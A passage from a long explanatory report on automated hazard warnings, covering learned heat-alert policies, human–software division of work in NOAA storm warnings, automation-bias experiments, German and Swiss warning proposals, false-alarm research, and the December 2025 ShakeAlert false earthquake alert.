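The admissions model restricts τ to values between 0 and 1, so it assumes that an alert always prevents some admissions. It also assumes that extra heat never makes an alert less effective. These restrictions help to detect a weak signal in noisy records, and the model explains only about 10% of the variation in admission rates. But if alerts did nothing, as the study of 20 cities suggests for most of those cities, the simulator would still show a policy preventing admissions.

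Considine and colleagues tested the policies on three summers held back from training, but they had fitted the admissions model to all eleven summers and used it both to train the policies and to score them. The test therefore shows that a policy can cope with weather it was not trained on, but not that the estimated effect of an alert is correct.

The budget also gives the software an unrealistic advantage. Forecasters issue more alerts in hot summers, so a budget equal to the number they eventually issued gives the software information on 1 May about how hot the summer will be. A real office would have to guess that number. Considine and colleagues suggest basing the budget on money, such as how many times a city can afford to open its cooling centres. That would remove the advantage, but a city that used up its budget in August would find it hard to justify sending no alerts in a September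 heatwave.

The reward also leaves out deaths, heat stroke and anyone not in Medicare's records for people aged 65 and over, such as a 40-year-old roofer who collapses in the heat. If the best days for preventing urinary infections differ from the best days for preventing heat stroke, the policy will favour the days that are best for preventing infections.

Considine and colleagues found that an alert seemed less effective after other recent alerts, which they interpret as evidence of warning fatigue. Another possible explanation is that people who closed their curtains and cancelled their plans on Monday have nothing left to do when Tuesday's alert arrives, so it adds little even though they take it seriously. The model doesn't distinguish correct alerts from false alarms, and it includes alerts more than two weeks old only through their effect on the remaining budget.

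The difference matters because the learned policy breaks up runs of alerts. If an alert lapses on Wednesday while the heat continues, some people may wrongly conclude that the danger has passed, and the simulator cannot penalise the policy for this. A city could avoid the problem by keeping the alert in force throughout a heatwave and using the policy only to decide when to send reminders.

Results also differed between counties, especially in humid regions. The learned policy did best where the budget was small, heatwaves were long and the estimated benefit of an alert varied most from day to day. In some counties it did worse than forecasters. The researchers had favoured counties with highly variable estimates when they picked the 30, so a national projection from this sample is likely to overstate the policy's benefit. They suggest using learned policies only where a preliminary model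 predicts a benefit, or using methods that guarantee a new policy is never worse than the old one.

### Chance and the forecaster

The best learned policy sets a probability of issuing an alert and then decides at random using that probability, so one day can get an alert while an identical day does not. A public agency would struggle to explain that difference after a death.

Considine and colleagues expect a person to make the final decision, and they argue that a forecaster learns more from a probability than from a yes or no. A forecaster would naturally issue an alert whenever the probability passed 50%, but when the team tested that rule, the median result fell from 0.042 above actual practice to 0.886 below it. Human approval could therefore turn the best policy in the study into one of the worst, even if nobody overruled the software or made an obvious mistake. Tests of such a system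 should include the forecasters who will use it.

To measure the effect of alerts, an office could choose at random whether to send one, but only on days very close to its threshold, where nobody knows whether an alert helps. It could then fairly compare the days with and without alerts. A few years of such data from many counties would provide a much better estimate of τ than the existing records, though only for borderline days.

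### Thresholds that officials can read

A simpler use of machine learning is to find a better threshold without changing the rest of the system. Masselot, Chebana and colleagues (2021) write in *Machine learning approaches to identify thresholds in a heat-health warning system context* that many existing thresholds have little statistical basis. Some places use a high percentile of temperature, and others rely on a few past disasters. Montreal issues a warning when the three-day averages of the forecast minimum and maximum temperatures exceed 20°C and 33°C, respectively.

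Masselot and colleagues tested four methods that search records of past weather and deaths for the point at which the danger rises sharply. The most reliable was the patient rule-induction method. It starts with all the summer days and removes the roughly 5% with the lowest values on one measure, such as minimum temperature. It repeats this many times, each time choosing the measure that leaves the steepest link between heat and deaths. It then picks the step where that link strengthened fastest, and the lowest remaining values become the new thresholds. The result has the same form as Montreal's current rule, so an official can read it, compare it with the old one and adjust a threshold by a degree.

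In simulations and on Montreal's records, the four methods predicted days of excess deaths better than the existing thresholds did. Masselot and colleagues scored them partly with the F-score, which combines the probability of detection (D) with precision (P), the share of alerts that are correct:

F = 2 × D × P / (D + P)

A system that detects 60% of dangerous days with 30% precision has the same F1 score, 0.40, as one that detects 30% with 60% precision, although the first misses 40% of dangerous days and the second misses 70%. An agency that considers misses worse than needless alerts should use the cost-loss rule instead.

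Such thresholds identify days when people are likely to die, whereas Considine and colleagues try to identify days when an alert would help. The second aim is better in principle, but the data for it are much poorer, because deaths on hot days are recorded while the effect of alerts on those deaths is still disputed. For now, a tuned local threshold looks like the better choice for most counties. In their experiment, it achieved about 70% of the learned policy's median gain, and an office could explain it to the public in one sentence.

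A later paper, *Rule-Bottleneck Reinforcement Learning* (Tec, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), tries to make learned policies readable as well. Each day a language model proposes several written rules, a learned policy selects one, and the language model applies it and explains the decision. Tec and colleagues report performance competitive with ordinary reinforcement learning, and people in a survey rated the explanations well. One example rule is to issue a warning above 105°F if at least three warnings remain, which a forecaster could check against the day's forecast in seconds. But the rule may change from one day to the next, and the forecaster can't tell from a clear explanation whether the rewards used to train the policy reflect how alerts affect people's health.

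## Storm warnings made by forecasters and automated guidance

A forecaster watching a line of thunderstorms may have only minutes to decide on a warning, compared with usually at least half a day for a heat alert. A dozen storms may need a decision at once. Software can follow all of them, but in the United States a person still issues every tornado warning. Researchers have spent years testing how forecasters and software should divide the work.

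### How a tornado warning is made

The National Weather Service's 122 local offices each issue warnings for their own group of counties. Hours before a storm, the national Storm Prediction Center may issue a tornado watch, which means only that conditions favour tornadoes. A tornado warning means someone has seen a tornado or a storm looks likely to produce one. It tells people in the storm's path to shelter immediately in a basement or a room in the middle of the building.

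The forecaster's main tool is Doppler radar, which measures how fast rain and hail are moving towards or away from the antenna. If strong motion towards the radar lies beside strong motion away from it, the air is rotating. Strong rotation low in a storm is grounds for a tornado warning, and so is a report of a tornado or funnel cloud from a volunteer spotter or the police. A severe thunderstorm warning requires expected winds of at least 58 mph or hail at least an inch across.

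The forecaster then draws a polygon around the area at risk and issues the warning. The forecaster can later shrink the polygon but not enlarge it, so a storm that turns or speeds up needs a new warning, and a fast-changing storm may need several.

No single number triggers a storm warning. The Weather Service has had software that detects hail and rotation since the 1990s, but forecasters have mostly used it as a safety net that prompts them to recheck a storm, according to Karstens, Correia and colleagues (2018), in *Development of a Human–Machine Mix for Forecasting Severe Convective Events*. They had some reason to be wary, because the software made false detections and a forecaster who relied on it might stop examining the radar properly.

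About three in four tornado warnings are false alarms. A warning also doesn't show how confident the forecaster was. A storm with a 95% chance of producing a tornado and one with a 50% chance can get the same warning. People in the path of a storm that falls just short of a warning may hear nothing.

### A probability for every storm

A research programme at NOAA, the Weather Service's parent agency, proposes replacing the yes-or-no warning with a probability that follows each storm. The guidance for severe thunderstorms comes from a model called ProbSevere, which outlines each storm on a radar image, tracks it, and updates the outline about every two minutes. It combines radar, satellite and lightning data with a short-range weather model to estimate the probability that the storm will produce severe weather. Cintineo (2018), one of the model's developers, argues that forecasters working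 by hand will sometimes miss relevant information in the data, especially when there are many storms.

Other software moves the outline forward along the storm's expected path, which produces a long swath on the map with the highest probabilities near its centre. It also estimates when the storm will reach each place. For example, a storm 15 miles from a town and moving at 30 mph should arrive in 30 minutes. If its true speed is anywhere from 25 to 35 mph, it will arrive in 26 to 36 minutes. The software can keep correcting these estimates, whereas a forecaster watching several storms has to return to each one.

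When forecasts give probabilities, someone must still decide whether to act. The researchers found this in 2015 when they gave emergency managers only probabilities. The managers' written plans relied on official warnings to trigger actions such as sounding sirens, so the managers tried to work out for themselves whether each probability amounted to a warning.

In 2016 the researchers brought warnings back and asked the forecasters to choose a probability threshold to mark the edge of each one. The forecasters' choices varied widely, and high thresholds could leave people close to the storm without a warning. In one example, the chance of severe weather rose above 80% only between 25 and 50 minutes ahead, so an 80% threshold produced a small polygon far down the storm's path that took effect several minutes after the forecaster issued it. The researchers dropped the thresholds in 2017 and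 drew each warning around the whole swath.

### Thirty forecasters in a test room

Karstens and colleagues tested the system every spring from 2014 to 2017 at NOAA's Hazardous Weather Testbed in Norman, Oklahoma. The four trials had places for 30 Weather Service forecasters, though three of those in 2017 had taken part before. Each forecaster spent a week there, working on live storms and on recordings of past storms played as if live. From 2015, emergency managers also took part, using the forecasts to make simulated decisions, and broadcasters joined them in 2016.

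After the 2015 trial, the researchers settled on four levels of automation.

| Level | Outline of the storm | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecaster | Forecaster |
| 2 | Forecaster | Software's first guess, which the forecaster may change |
| 3 | Software | Software's first guess, which the forecaster may change |
| 4 | Software | Software |

The other information was the storm's speed and direction, the uncertainty in both, how its probability would change over time, and a written discussion. By default, the software labelled its own storms as advisories, which are milder than warnings, and only a forecaster could upgrade one to a warning. Warnings therefore required human approval, and a dangerous storm remained an advisory if the forecaster never got to it.

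Forecasters varied the level of automation by storm, tending to leave weak storms to the software and to take complete control of the most severe ones. They also refused most of the automated help for tornadoes. In 2015 the software marked so many areas of rotation that forecasters deleted its outlines and started again, and they recommended that tornado forecasts remain manual. Karstens and colleagues considered this workable because an office rarely has more than four or five tornado warnings in force, even at the busiest moments.

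How much forecasters used the software for severe thunderstorms depended heavily on its design. In 2015 they made about 60% of their forecasts entirely by hand. A year later they left the outline to the software in more than 80% of forecasts. The model had changed little, but the researchers had added a checkbox for switching control of the outline between forecaster and software. The 2015 figure is therefore not a measure of how much forecasters distrusted the model.

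When forecasters used the software, they changed the outline in 10–20% of forecasts and the speed or direction in 40–50%, but they replaced the written discussion and the probability trend more than 80% of the time. At first the software crudely assumed that every storm's probability would decline steadily, which forecasters had good reason to reject. After the researchers added a model of how probabilities actually change, forecasters' use of the software's probabilities rose from about 5% to 30%.

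The six emergency managers in the 2017 trial valued the written discussion most, and all of them rated its importance 10 out of 10. They ranked the time of arrival second and the probability itself fifth or sixth. Six people are too few to be conclusive, but their answers suggest that forecasters were right to spend time on the text.

Forecasters also differed in how readily they issued warnings. About two thirds of their products were warnings and the rest advisories, but the share of warnings ranged from about 50% to 95% across individual forecasters. Some of that variation could reflect the storms they handled. The rest would mean that a resident's chance of getting a warning depended partly on who was on duty, even though every forecaster had the same software.

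### Did the forecasters' changes help?

Karstens and colleagues counted the changes forecasters made to the software's output but did not score the forecasts with and without those changes, so their trials cannot show whether overriding the software usually improved the forecasts. Results from other work at the testbed are mixed.

The team's earlier paper, *Evaluation of a Probabilistic Forecasting Methodology for Severe Convective Weather* (2015), compared forecasters' probabilities with ordinary warnings in two hailstorms. The probabilities were more skilful and reduced the area under a warning that had no hail. However, the usual scores for warnings got worse as the probability threshold rose, which the researchers attributed to a scoring method designed for yes-or-no warnings.

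That work also compared the software's forecasts with the forecasters' own. According to the summary by Karstens and colleagues, the automated forecasts were potentially better calibrated and had a smaller false alarm area, but they did worse on the standard verification scores. If so, the choice between them depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

Forecasters' changes could also do harm. The conference paper *Verification and Analysis of Probabilistic Hazards Information Guidance* reports that forecasters struggled to understand the reasoning behind the automated guidance, which in many cases led them to make frequent and "sometimes detrimental" adjustments. A forecaster who does not know why the software gives a storm 70% cannot tell whether that figure already accounts for the hail on the radar. If it does, raising it to 85% because of the hail would count the same evidence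 twice.

The Brier score, on which lower is better, can be used to calculate the harm of overriding the software without new information for a single storm. If storms like it are severe 70% of the time, a forecast of 70% has an average score of 0.21, and a forecaster who raises it to 85% worsens the score to 0.2325. If the forecaster has seen something the software didn't account for, and the true chance is 85%, the same change improves the average score from 0.15 to 0.1275. An override therefore helps only if it adds new information, such as a spotter's report.

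### Workload

James, Ling and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasters’ Cognitive Task Analysis and Mental Workload Analysis*, studied the nine forecasters in the 2016 trial, who had an average of 13.9 years' experience issuing warnings. Each took a turn at handling tornadoes, severe thunderstorms and lightning. After each session they rated their workload on NASA's Task Load Index, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 100 that covers mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration, among other things.

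| Hazard | Automated guidance | Storm areas handled per case | Time per update | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe thunderstorm | Yes | 7.3 | 163 seconds | 44 |
| Lightning | Yes | 14.5 | 189 seconds | 47 |
| Tornado | No | 4.3 | 303 seconds | 58 |

The software may have let forecasters handle more storms with less effort, but tornadoes would probably have been the most tiring hazard to forecast even with software, because they are smaller, develop faster and are more dangerous than the others. In a fair test, some forecasters would get automated guidance for a hazard and others working on the same storms would not.

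One forecaster said that the automatic outlines "helped save time and thought" because they picked out areas of concern. But the software tracked small, short-lived storms badly. In a recorded case near Atlanta with many such storms, the workload for severe thunderstorms was 48, compared with 39 in a case near Oklahoma City with a few large storms. For tornadoes, the workload was much higher in the Oklahoma City case, at 72 compared with 40.

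In 2016, a forecaster who changed part of a storm's automated forecast had to maintain that part for the rest of the storm's life. Forecasters could comfortably manage only four or five storms at once, so each override left them less capacity for other work. A forecaster might reasonably leave a small error alone to avoid the extra work, which an observer could mistake for automation bias. In 2017, the researchers added a way to hand control back to the software.

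The software also sometimes merged two storms without notifying the forecaster, who would return to a storm and find that it had disappeared into another, along with its notes. During the trial, the researchers changed the software to display proposed mergers as blue shapes, which the forecaster could accept or block. In a system used for real warnings, an unannounced merger could remove information that emergency managers were relying on.

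### What forecasters think of AI guidance

More recent studies cover guidance from machine learning, in which software learns from past storms how to predict new ones. *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters’ Perceptions of AI/ML and Its Use* is based on interviews with 29 forecasters between October 2021 and July 2023. In a summary of the interviews, McGovern (2025) reports that 16 forecasters discussed severe weather and examined prototype guidance for it, while 13 did the same for coastal fog. Their familiarity with machine learning varied widely. One had used it for a master's degree, while another did not know which existing products were based on it. They were still open to using it in their work.

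Forecasters can be open to a tool without trusting it to the right degree. Interviewers mentioned AI in 17 interviews but not in the other 12, a design that could show whether the label itself changes forecasters' opinions. At the 2021 testbed, participants rated machine learning products about the same as other guidance, which suggests that the label matters less than one might expect.

*Exploring the Usefulness of Machine Learning Severe Weather Guidance* describes a 2022 trial that evaluated participants' forecasts as well as their opinions. One group had a system that runs many versions of a short-range storm model, and the other had the same system plus machine learning estimates of the risk of tornadoes, hail and wind. Both groups wrote outlooks for one-hour periods, and those from the group with machine learning scored better on several measures for all three hazards.

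This group was not significantly more confident than the other, and its members reported looking at more products. Both findings are reassuring, because over-reliance would probably have made them more confident and less inclined to check. The trial also included graphics explaining the model's estimates, which participants said improved their understanding but added to their workload. The extra workload matters more for a warning due in five minutes than for an hourly outlook.

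### Experiments with planted errors

To measure automation bias, researchers have to know when the software is wrong, so they usually plant the errors themselves. The best-known experiment is in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students in a simulated flight task had to watch a set of gauges and respond to certain readings. Some also had a computer aid that told them when to respond. The students knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid was very reliable but not perfect.

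The aid sometimes failed to mention an event that was visible on the gauges. Students with the aid missed about 41% of these events, while those without it missed about 3%. Failing to act because the software gave no alert is an error of omission. The aid also sometimes recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, and students made an error of commission by following the recommendation about 65% of the time.

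Experiments with professionals suggest that training does not solve the problem. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier and colleagues tested airline pilots in a simulated cockpit, and the pilots missed about 55% of the planted automation failures. Pilots also shut down a healthy engine after a false fire message, although the other engine instruments gave normal readings.

Experience may partly protect people from following wrong automated advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got about 20% right and the most experienced about 46%.

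### How far this applies to forecasters

The error rates themselves do not apply outside the experiments, because they depend on how often the software is wrong, how obvious the contrary evidence is and how much else the person has to do, all of which the experimenters chose. The students also had little practice, and nobody's life depended on their decisions.

A more important difference is that the gauges in the student experiment were never wrong, so anyone who followed the aid against them was clearly making a mistake. A forecaster's radar, however, can miss rotation close to the ground or in a distant storm, and a spotter can mistake a ragged cloud for a funnel. When the software and the radar disagree, the software is sometimes right, and a forecaster who follows it may be weighing the evidence properly. Counting how often forecasters agree with the software therefore doesn't measure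 their automation bias.

The testbed results also provide evidence against deference, since forecasters replaced the software's probability trend in over 80% of cases. But these forecasters had years of experience, and the trials encouraged them to criticise the tools. A forecaster who has used the same software for five years without serious trouble may behave more like the pilots.

Errors of omission seem more likely. James and colleagues found that forecasters used the automated probabilities to decide which storms to examine first. This is sensible when there are 30 storms on the map, but a dangerous storm that the software rates at 10% is left until last. The forecaster never sees the evidence that contradicts the rating and so cannot overrule it, and people under the storm get no warning.

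Researchers could use the testbed to measure directly how a falsely low score affects forecasters' warnings. They could replay a past outbreak to two groups of forecasters, lower the software's probability for one storm that produced a tornado, and give the guidance to only one group. They would then compare how many forecasters in each group warned for that storm, and how soon. They could also raise the probability for a harmless storm and count the unnecessary warnings.

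### AutoWARN: software proposes, a forecaster edits

Germany's weather service, the Deutscher Wetterdienst, has used a semi-automatic system called AutoWARN for many years. *AutoWARN* (Reichert, 2009) describes how the system combines observations, radar, forecasts for the next few hours and longer-range weather models. It uses these to propose warnings, which it updates constantly. A forecaster checks the proposals and changes them where necessary, and the system then exports the result for distribution.

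Schröder, Reichert and Heizenreder (2015) write in *The automated generation of weather warning proposals* that official German warnings are "not issued by a fully automated system but manually by forecasters". They say the automated proposals are meant to help forecasters cope with a growing volume of data.

AutoWARN has to combine many conflicting forecasts into one proposal. *Improving Decision Support Systems for the Operational Weather and Warning Services* (Reichert and Schröder, 2018) describes a product called ModelMIX that does this statistically. It compares past sets of forecasts with the weather that followed and uses the differences to correct new ones. If the models have tended to underestimate gusts, for instance, it raises the estimate. This calibrates the forecast before a forecaster sees it, which should leave the forecaster less to correct.

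MeteoSwiss, the Swiss weather service, is developing an algorithm that turns forecasts into proposed warnings for forecasters to edit. *Generating automatic warning proposals for forecasters at MeteoSwiss* (Beusch and Mahlstein, 2025) describes the method for heavy rain. The algorithm identifies areas where the forecast rain exceeds a limit and gives each one a start and an end time. If the end times differ a lot within a large area, it splits the area into smaller ones. Forecasters supplied constraints for the proposals, so their judgement informs the design as well as the final edit.

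When software proposes a warning, the forecaster saves time by not starting with a blank map. However, the forecaster could miss storms in areas where the software proposed nothing, because those areas seem to need no attention. An agency can check for this by saving every proposal with the warning the forecaster issued and comparing both with the weather that followed. If the edited warnings cover more storms with the same number of false alarms, the forecasters are improving on the proposals. If the edited warnings do worse for one type of hazard, the agency could leave warnings for that hazard to the software.

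The Deutscher Wetterdienst is exploring automation that goes further. In *First Results and Evaluation of Automated Wind Gust Warnings*, Felsberg, Königer and colleagues (2025) reported early results as part of a programme to provide warnings tailored to individual users. By September 2026, the prototype also covered frost and rain, according to Felsberg and colleagues in *Automated Warnings*. The agency forecasts up to seven days ahead, and different users need different amounts of notice, so a forecaster could hardly prepare a separate warning for every kind of user on each of those days.

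### Do false alarms cost lives?

How cautious a forecaster or a program should be depends partly on how false alarms affect people's response to warnings. The strongest evidence that false alarms do harm comes from *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009). The study used US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 to test whether tornadoes killed more people in areas with higher false alarm ratios, after allowing for other factors.

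An increase of one standard deviation in the false alarm ratio, a typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12–29% and expected injuries by 14–32%. The result was consistent when they calculated the ratio over different areas and periods. They also estimated that a fall in the national ratio during those years had reduced deaths by 4–11%.

Warning fatigue is the natural explanation, but the study counted casualties and did not observe whether anyone took shelter. An area with a high ratio could also differ in some way that the analysis missed. For example, if tornadoes there are harder to see on radar, the office might issue more false alarms and also give later or vaguer warnings of real tornadoes.

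Surveys can examine the explanation more directly, but their results conflict. Fadurudeen, whose chatbot study appears earlier, summarises two. Trainor and colleagues found that a county's actual false alarm ratio predicted how people responded to warnings, which fits the casualty figures, but did not predict what they believed the ratio to be. Lim and colleagues surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States and concluded that fears of a cry-wolf effect may be exaggerated.

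Lim and colleagues found that residents overestimated the accuracy of tornado warnings. As in the other survey, people's beliefs about the false alarm ratio were unrelated to the actual ratio. Unlike in that survey, the actual ratio did not predict whether people would take protective action. Residents who believed that false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter. Perhaps people who pay close attention to warnings notice more of the false ones and also respond more readily.

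### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. Deaths depend on how people respond, but also on the tornado's strength, the time of day and whether people live in mobile homes. Survey answers describe behaviour more directly, but people may forget what they did, or say they would take shelter when they would actually go outside to look. The surveys may therefore understate warning fatigue, and some of the deaths that the casualty study attributes to it may have had other causes.

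The studies' results also depend on what counts as a false alarm. The Weather Service counts a tornado warning as false if no tornado occurs in the warned area while the warning is in force. Trainor and colleagues found that the public's definitions vary widely. For example, people may consider a warning correct if a violent gust tears tiles off their roof, even without a tornado, or false if they see blue sky, even though a tornado hit a farm ten miles away.

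A tornado warning can count as a hit for the agency that issued it even though the tornado misses nearly everyone who took shelter. In an invented example, a warning covers 250 square miles, and a tornado in that area leaves a track five miles long and a tenth of a mile wide. The track covers half a square mile, so if homes are evenly spread, only one household in 500 is in its path.

This may also explain why people's beliefs do not follow the official false alarm ratio. If 75% of warnings are false, a household in this example is in a tornado's path in one of every 2,000 warnings. If the agency reduces the ratio to 60%, that becomes one in 1,250. A family that receives three warnings a year would never notice this change from its own experience. It might notice how often the sirens sound or what the local television station says about each warning.

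The results from Trainor and colleagues are hard to explain, because people do not perceive the ratio that seems to influence what they do. People might learn from each false alarm without keeping count. The ratio might also be a proxy for something else about the county, such as how often it gets severe storms. Neither survey can settle this, because both compare people in different places and could not vary the number of false alarms.

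The exceptionally deadly tornadoes of 2011 persuaded many people that frequent false alarms can lead to deaths. Almost 80% of warnings in Birmingham, Alabama, were false, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* (2017), and the local television meteorologist James Spann had no doubt that this high ratio had killed people. The Weather Service reached a similar conclusion about Joplin, Missouri. In the following years, forecasters issued fewer false alarms, but they also missed more tornadoes and gave people less time to take shelter.

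It is unclear whether that trade saved lives. Simmons and Sutter estimated that false alarms and warning times affect casualties by about the same amount, and concluded that the Weather Service could not reduce casualties just by trading one for the other. If they are right, moving the threshold in either direction achieves little, and a larger gain would have to come from forecasts that better distinguish dangerous storms from harmless ones. But if Lim and colleagues are right that false alarms do little to discourage people from acting on warnings, the Weather Service should accept more false alarms to warn of more tornadoes.

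## Earthquake alerts sent with no human check

Nobody approves an earthquake alert before it goes out, because the shaking would arrive first. Software detects the earthquake, estimates its size, forecasts the shaking and tells people to take cover, often in less than ten seconds. People can choose the thresholds in advance and correct mistakes afterwards, but any check on the alert itself has to be automatic. Such checks have not always worked. ShakeAlert, which the US Geological Survey (USGS) runs on the West Coast, warned people of an earthquake that never happened, and Android Earthquake Alerts, which Google runs in nearly 100 countries, gave almost no useful warning of one that killed tens of thousands of people.

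### How a warning gets ahead of the shaking

Both systems detect earthquakes that have already started rather than predicting them. They can give a warning because an earthquake sends out two main kinds of wave. Primary waves, or P-waves, travel at about 6 km a second and do little damage. Secondary waves, or S-waves, do most of the damage but travel at only 3 to 4 km a second, according to ETV Bharat's *How Google Warned Android Users Seconds Before Venezuela's Earthquakes Struck* (2026). Sensors near the source detect the P-waves, and a message sent at close to the speed of light can then overtake the S-waves.

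If S-waves travel at 3.5 km a second, a place d kilometres from the source gets a warning of roughly

d / 3.5 − t

seconds, where t is the time between the start of the earthquake and the arrival of the alert. In January 2026, ShakeAlert issued its first message 6.5 seconds after an earthquake began near Indio, California, and the MyShake app reached the first phone 0.3 seconds later. In April, near Boulder Creek, the two steps took 4.9 and 2.1 seconds. Both figures come from Cal OES's *California Earthquake Early Warning Advisory Board Meeting* (2026), a set of slides from the state's emergency services office.

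If t is 7 seconds, a town 100 km away gets about 22 seconds of warning and a town 50 km away gets about 7. Anyone within about 25 km gets none, although the shaking is usually strongest there. The flood officers in Ryde had hours, but if a seismologist took 30 more seconds to check the data and release the alert, the area with no warning would extend to about 130 km. The town at 100 km would then get its alert after the shaking had begun.

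People review ShakeAlert's messages only after an earthquake. According to ShakeAlert, software writes a summary for each earthquake with an estimated magnitude of 3.5 or more, and a person reviews the messages if the estimate is at least 4.0.

### Who gets an alert

Magnitude measures the size of an earthquake at its source, so each earthquake has only one magnitude. Intensity measures how strongly the ground shakes at a particular place. On the Modified Mercalli scale, an intensity of 3 is weak shaking, 4 is light, 5 is moderate and 8 is severe. The software uses its estimates of the earthquake's magnitude and location to forecast the intensity in each area, and this forecast is the risk index that determines who gets an alert.

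Several services deliver ShakeAlert's warnings in California, each with its own thresholds. Most of the thresholds below come from Cal OES's *California Earthquake Early Warning Business Plan Update* (2026).

| Service | Minimum magnitude | Minimum forecast shaking |
|---|---|---|
| MyShake app | 4.5 | Weak (3) |
| Android phones | 4.5 | Weak (3) |
| Wireless Emergency Alerts | 5.0 | Light (4) |
| Apple's earthquake alerts | 5.0 | Light (4) |

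Some people will object to the alert thresholds wherever they are set. In June 2026, a magnitude 5.6 earthquake in Mendocino County set off alerts for over a million people, according to CBS News' *Northern California 5.6 magnitude earthquake prompts ShakeAlerts for over 1 million people* (2026). People in Oakland and Berkeley who had felt almost nothing wondered why their phones had sounded. ABC7 News' *Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake* (2026) attributes this to the "weak" intensity threshold. Four months earlier, over 5,000 people reported feeling a magnitude 4.2 earthquake near San Ramon, but neither MyShake nor Google sent an alert. People made similar complaints in 2019, when a magnitude 6.4 earthquake struck southern California. The system registered 48 seconds of possible warning, but the public in Los Angeles received no alert, according to HSToday's *ShakeAlertLA*.

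The cost-loss rule supports a low threshold for earthquake alerts, because getting under a table takes a few seconds and could prevent a serious injury. In April 2025, a magnitude 5.2 earthquake near Julian, California, caused little or no damage but triggered about 690,000 MyShake alerts and 6.8 million Android alerts, each a brief interruption.

### What a higher threshold costs

Raising the magnitude threshold also delays alerts for large earthquakes. A large earthquake looks small at first because the fault takes time to break, and the estimated magnitude grows as more data arrive. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) traces this growth for a magnitude 6.2 earthquake under the Sea of Marmara, off north-western Turkey, on 23 April 2025. The last column assumes that S-waves travel at 3.5 km a second.

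| Google's live magnitude estimate | Time since the start | Distance S-waves had travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 4.83 | 5.7 seconds | 20 km |
| 5.03 | About 9 seconds | 32 km |
| 5.82 | 12.7 seconds | 44 km |
| 6.04 | 17.1 seconds | 60 km |

Google's threshold is magnitude 4.5, so the first alert went out after 5.7 seconds. With a threshold of 6.0, it would have gone out after 17.1 seconds, too late for anyone within 60 km. But the higher threshold would also have meant fewer needless alerts over the years, because smaller earthquakes would not qualify and the software would have longer to recognise a false reading. A burst of noise usually affects a few sensors and then stops, whereas a real earthquake sets off more sensors every second.

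Raising the intensity threshold does not change when alerts go out, but it excludes the people furthest from the earthquake, who would have had the longest warning and been in the least danger.

### The magnitude 5.9 earthquake that never happened

At 8:07 a.m. on 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert issued a message about a magnitude 5.9 earthquake 14 miles east of Carson City, Nevada, but no earthquake had occurred. The automatic summary from ShakeAlert (2025) forecast moderate shaking in Carson City in about 7 seconds and light shaking in Reno in about 12. People in the San Francisco Bay Area, about 180 miles away, received phone alerts with the instruction "DROP! COVER! HOLD ON!", according to a Reuters report in Aletihad.

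The software had relied on signals from five seismometers near the California–Nevada border, according to USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026). Three stations produced false readings because of faulty communications between Reno and ShakeAlert's data centres. At the fourth, the seismometer had malfunctioned. The fifth, in a town, had picked up local noise, which is common but rarely strong enough to matter.

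The intensity thresholds determined how far the false alert spread. Wireless Emergency Alerts, which reach phones without an app, go only to areas where the software forecasts at least light shaking, such as Reno and South Lake Tahoe. MyShake also alerts people who can expect weak shaking, so the warning reached the Bay Area. With a higher intensity threshold, most of those people would not have been alerted. None of the magnitude thresholds would have stopped the alert, because the false magnitude estimate was well above all of them.

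### Why five stations were not enough

ShakeAlert has safeguards against signals like these, but USGS concluded they "proved insufficient in this case". Angie Lux, a scientist at the Berkeley Seismology Lab, which helps run the system, said ShakeAlert should have discarded the bad data. *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (Graff, 2025) also reports a preliminary finding that a faulty power system at one Nevada station contributed to the false alert.

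Requiring signals from several stations is a natural substitute for a person's approval, but it works well only if the stations fail independently. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five stations has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sending a false signal at a given moment. If the faults are unrelated, the chance of all five sending one together is 1 in 1,000 trillion. If three of the stations depend on one communications link with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, there are only three independent sources, and the chance of a joint failure is a million times higher, at 1 in a billion.

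Other checks could catch a false agreement between stations. P-waves from a real earthquake reach the nearest station first and a station 30 km further along their path about 5 seconds later, a pattern that unrelated malfunctions would match only by luck. The software can also check for stations that detected nothing. A magnitude 5.9 earthquake would shake every working seismometer around Carson City, so getting no signal from most of them would be strong evidence against it. USGS has not said publicly which of these checks ShakeAlert used that morning or how the five signals passed them.

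The best check might come from sensors that share no equipment with the seismometers, such as phones. Thousands of phones were presumably lying still in Reno and Carson City, and none would have detected a P-wave. But waiting for their data would delay alerts, and a desert with few residents would have too few phones to justify blocking one.

### Withdrawing an alert that has already worked

USGS removed the earthquake from its website within moments and cancelled the alert. It then posted "There was no M5.9 earthquake" on X, according to SFist's *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out* (2026). The correction could reassure people, but it came too late to stop them from taking cover. A person given 7 seconds' notice can tell from the lack of shaking that something is wrong before any official can say so.

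A late correction matters more when machines act on the alert. Cal OES is paying for equipment that opens fire station doors when an alert arrives, and it encourages businesses and transport operators to shut valves or slow trains automatically. A false alert would also trigger these actions. A door opened by mistake is easy to close. Other actions may not be worth automating even when the alerts are right. Estimates that Cal OES presented for Los Angeles International Airport put the benefits of shutting off gas at 17 times the cost, but the benefits of stopping the lifts at a fifth of the cost.

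Lux said the December alert was the first the system had sent by mistake since it began issuing warnings in October 2019. Yaareb Altaweel, a USGS geophysicist, also knew of no earlier false alert like it, though he had seen the system overestimate real earthquakes until the seismologist on duty corrected it. But Cal OES attributes about 70% of "false and missed alerts" to one area, the Mendocino Triple Junction off northern California, which implies that there have been other false alerts. The agency may be counting alerts with a badly wrong size or location, or messages that never reached a phone.

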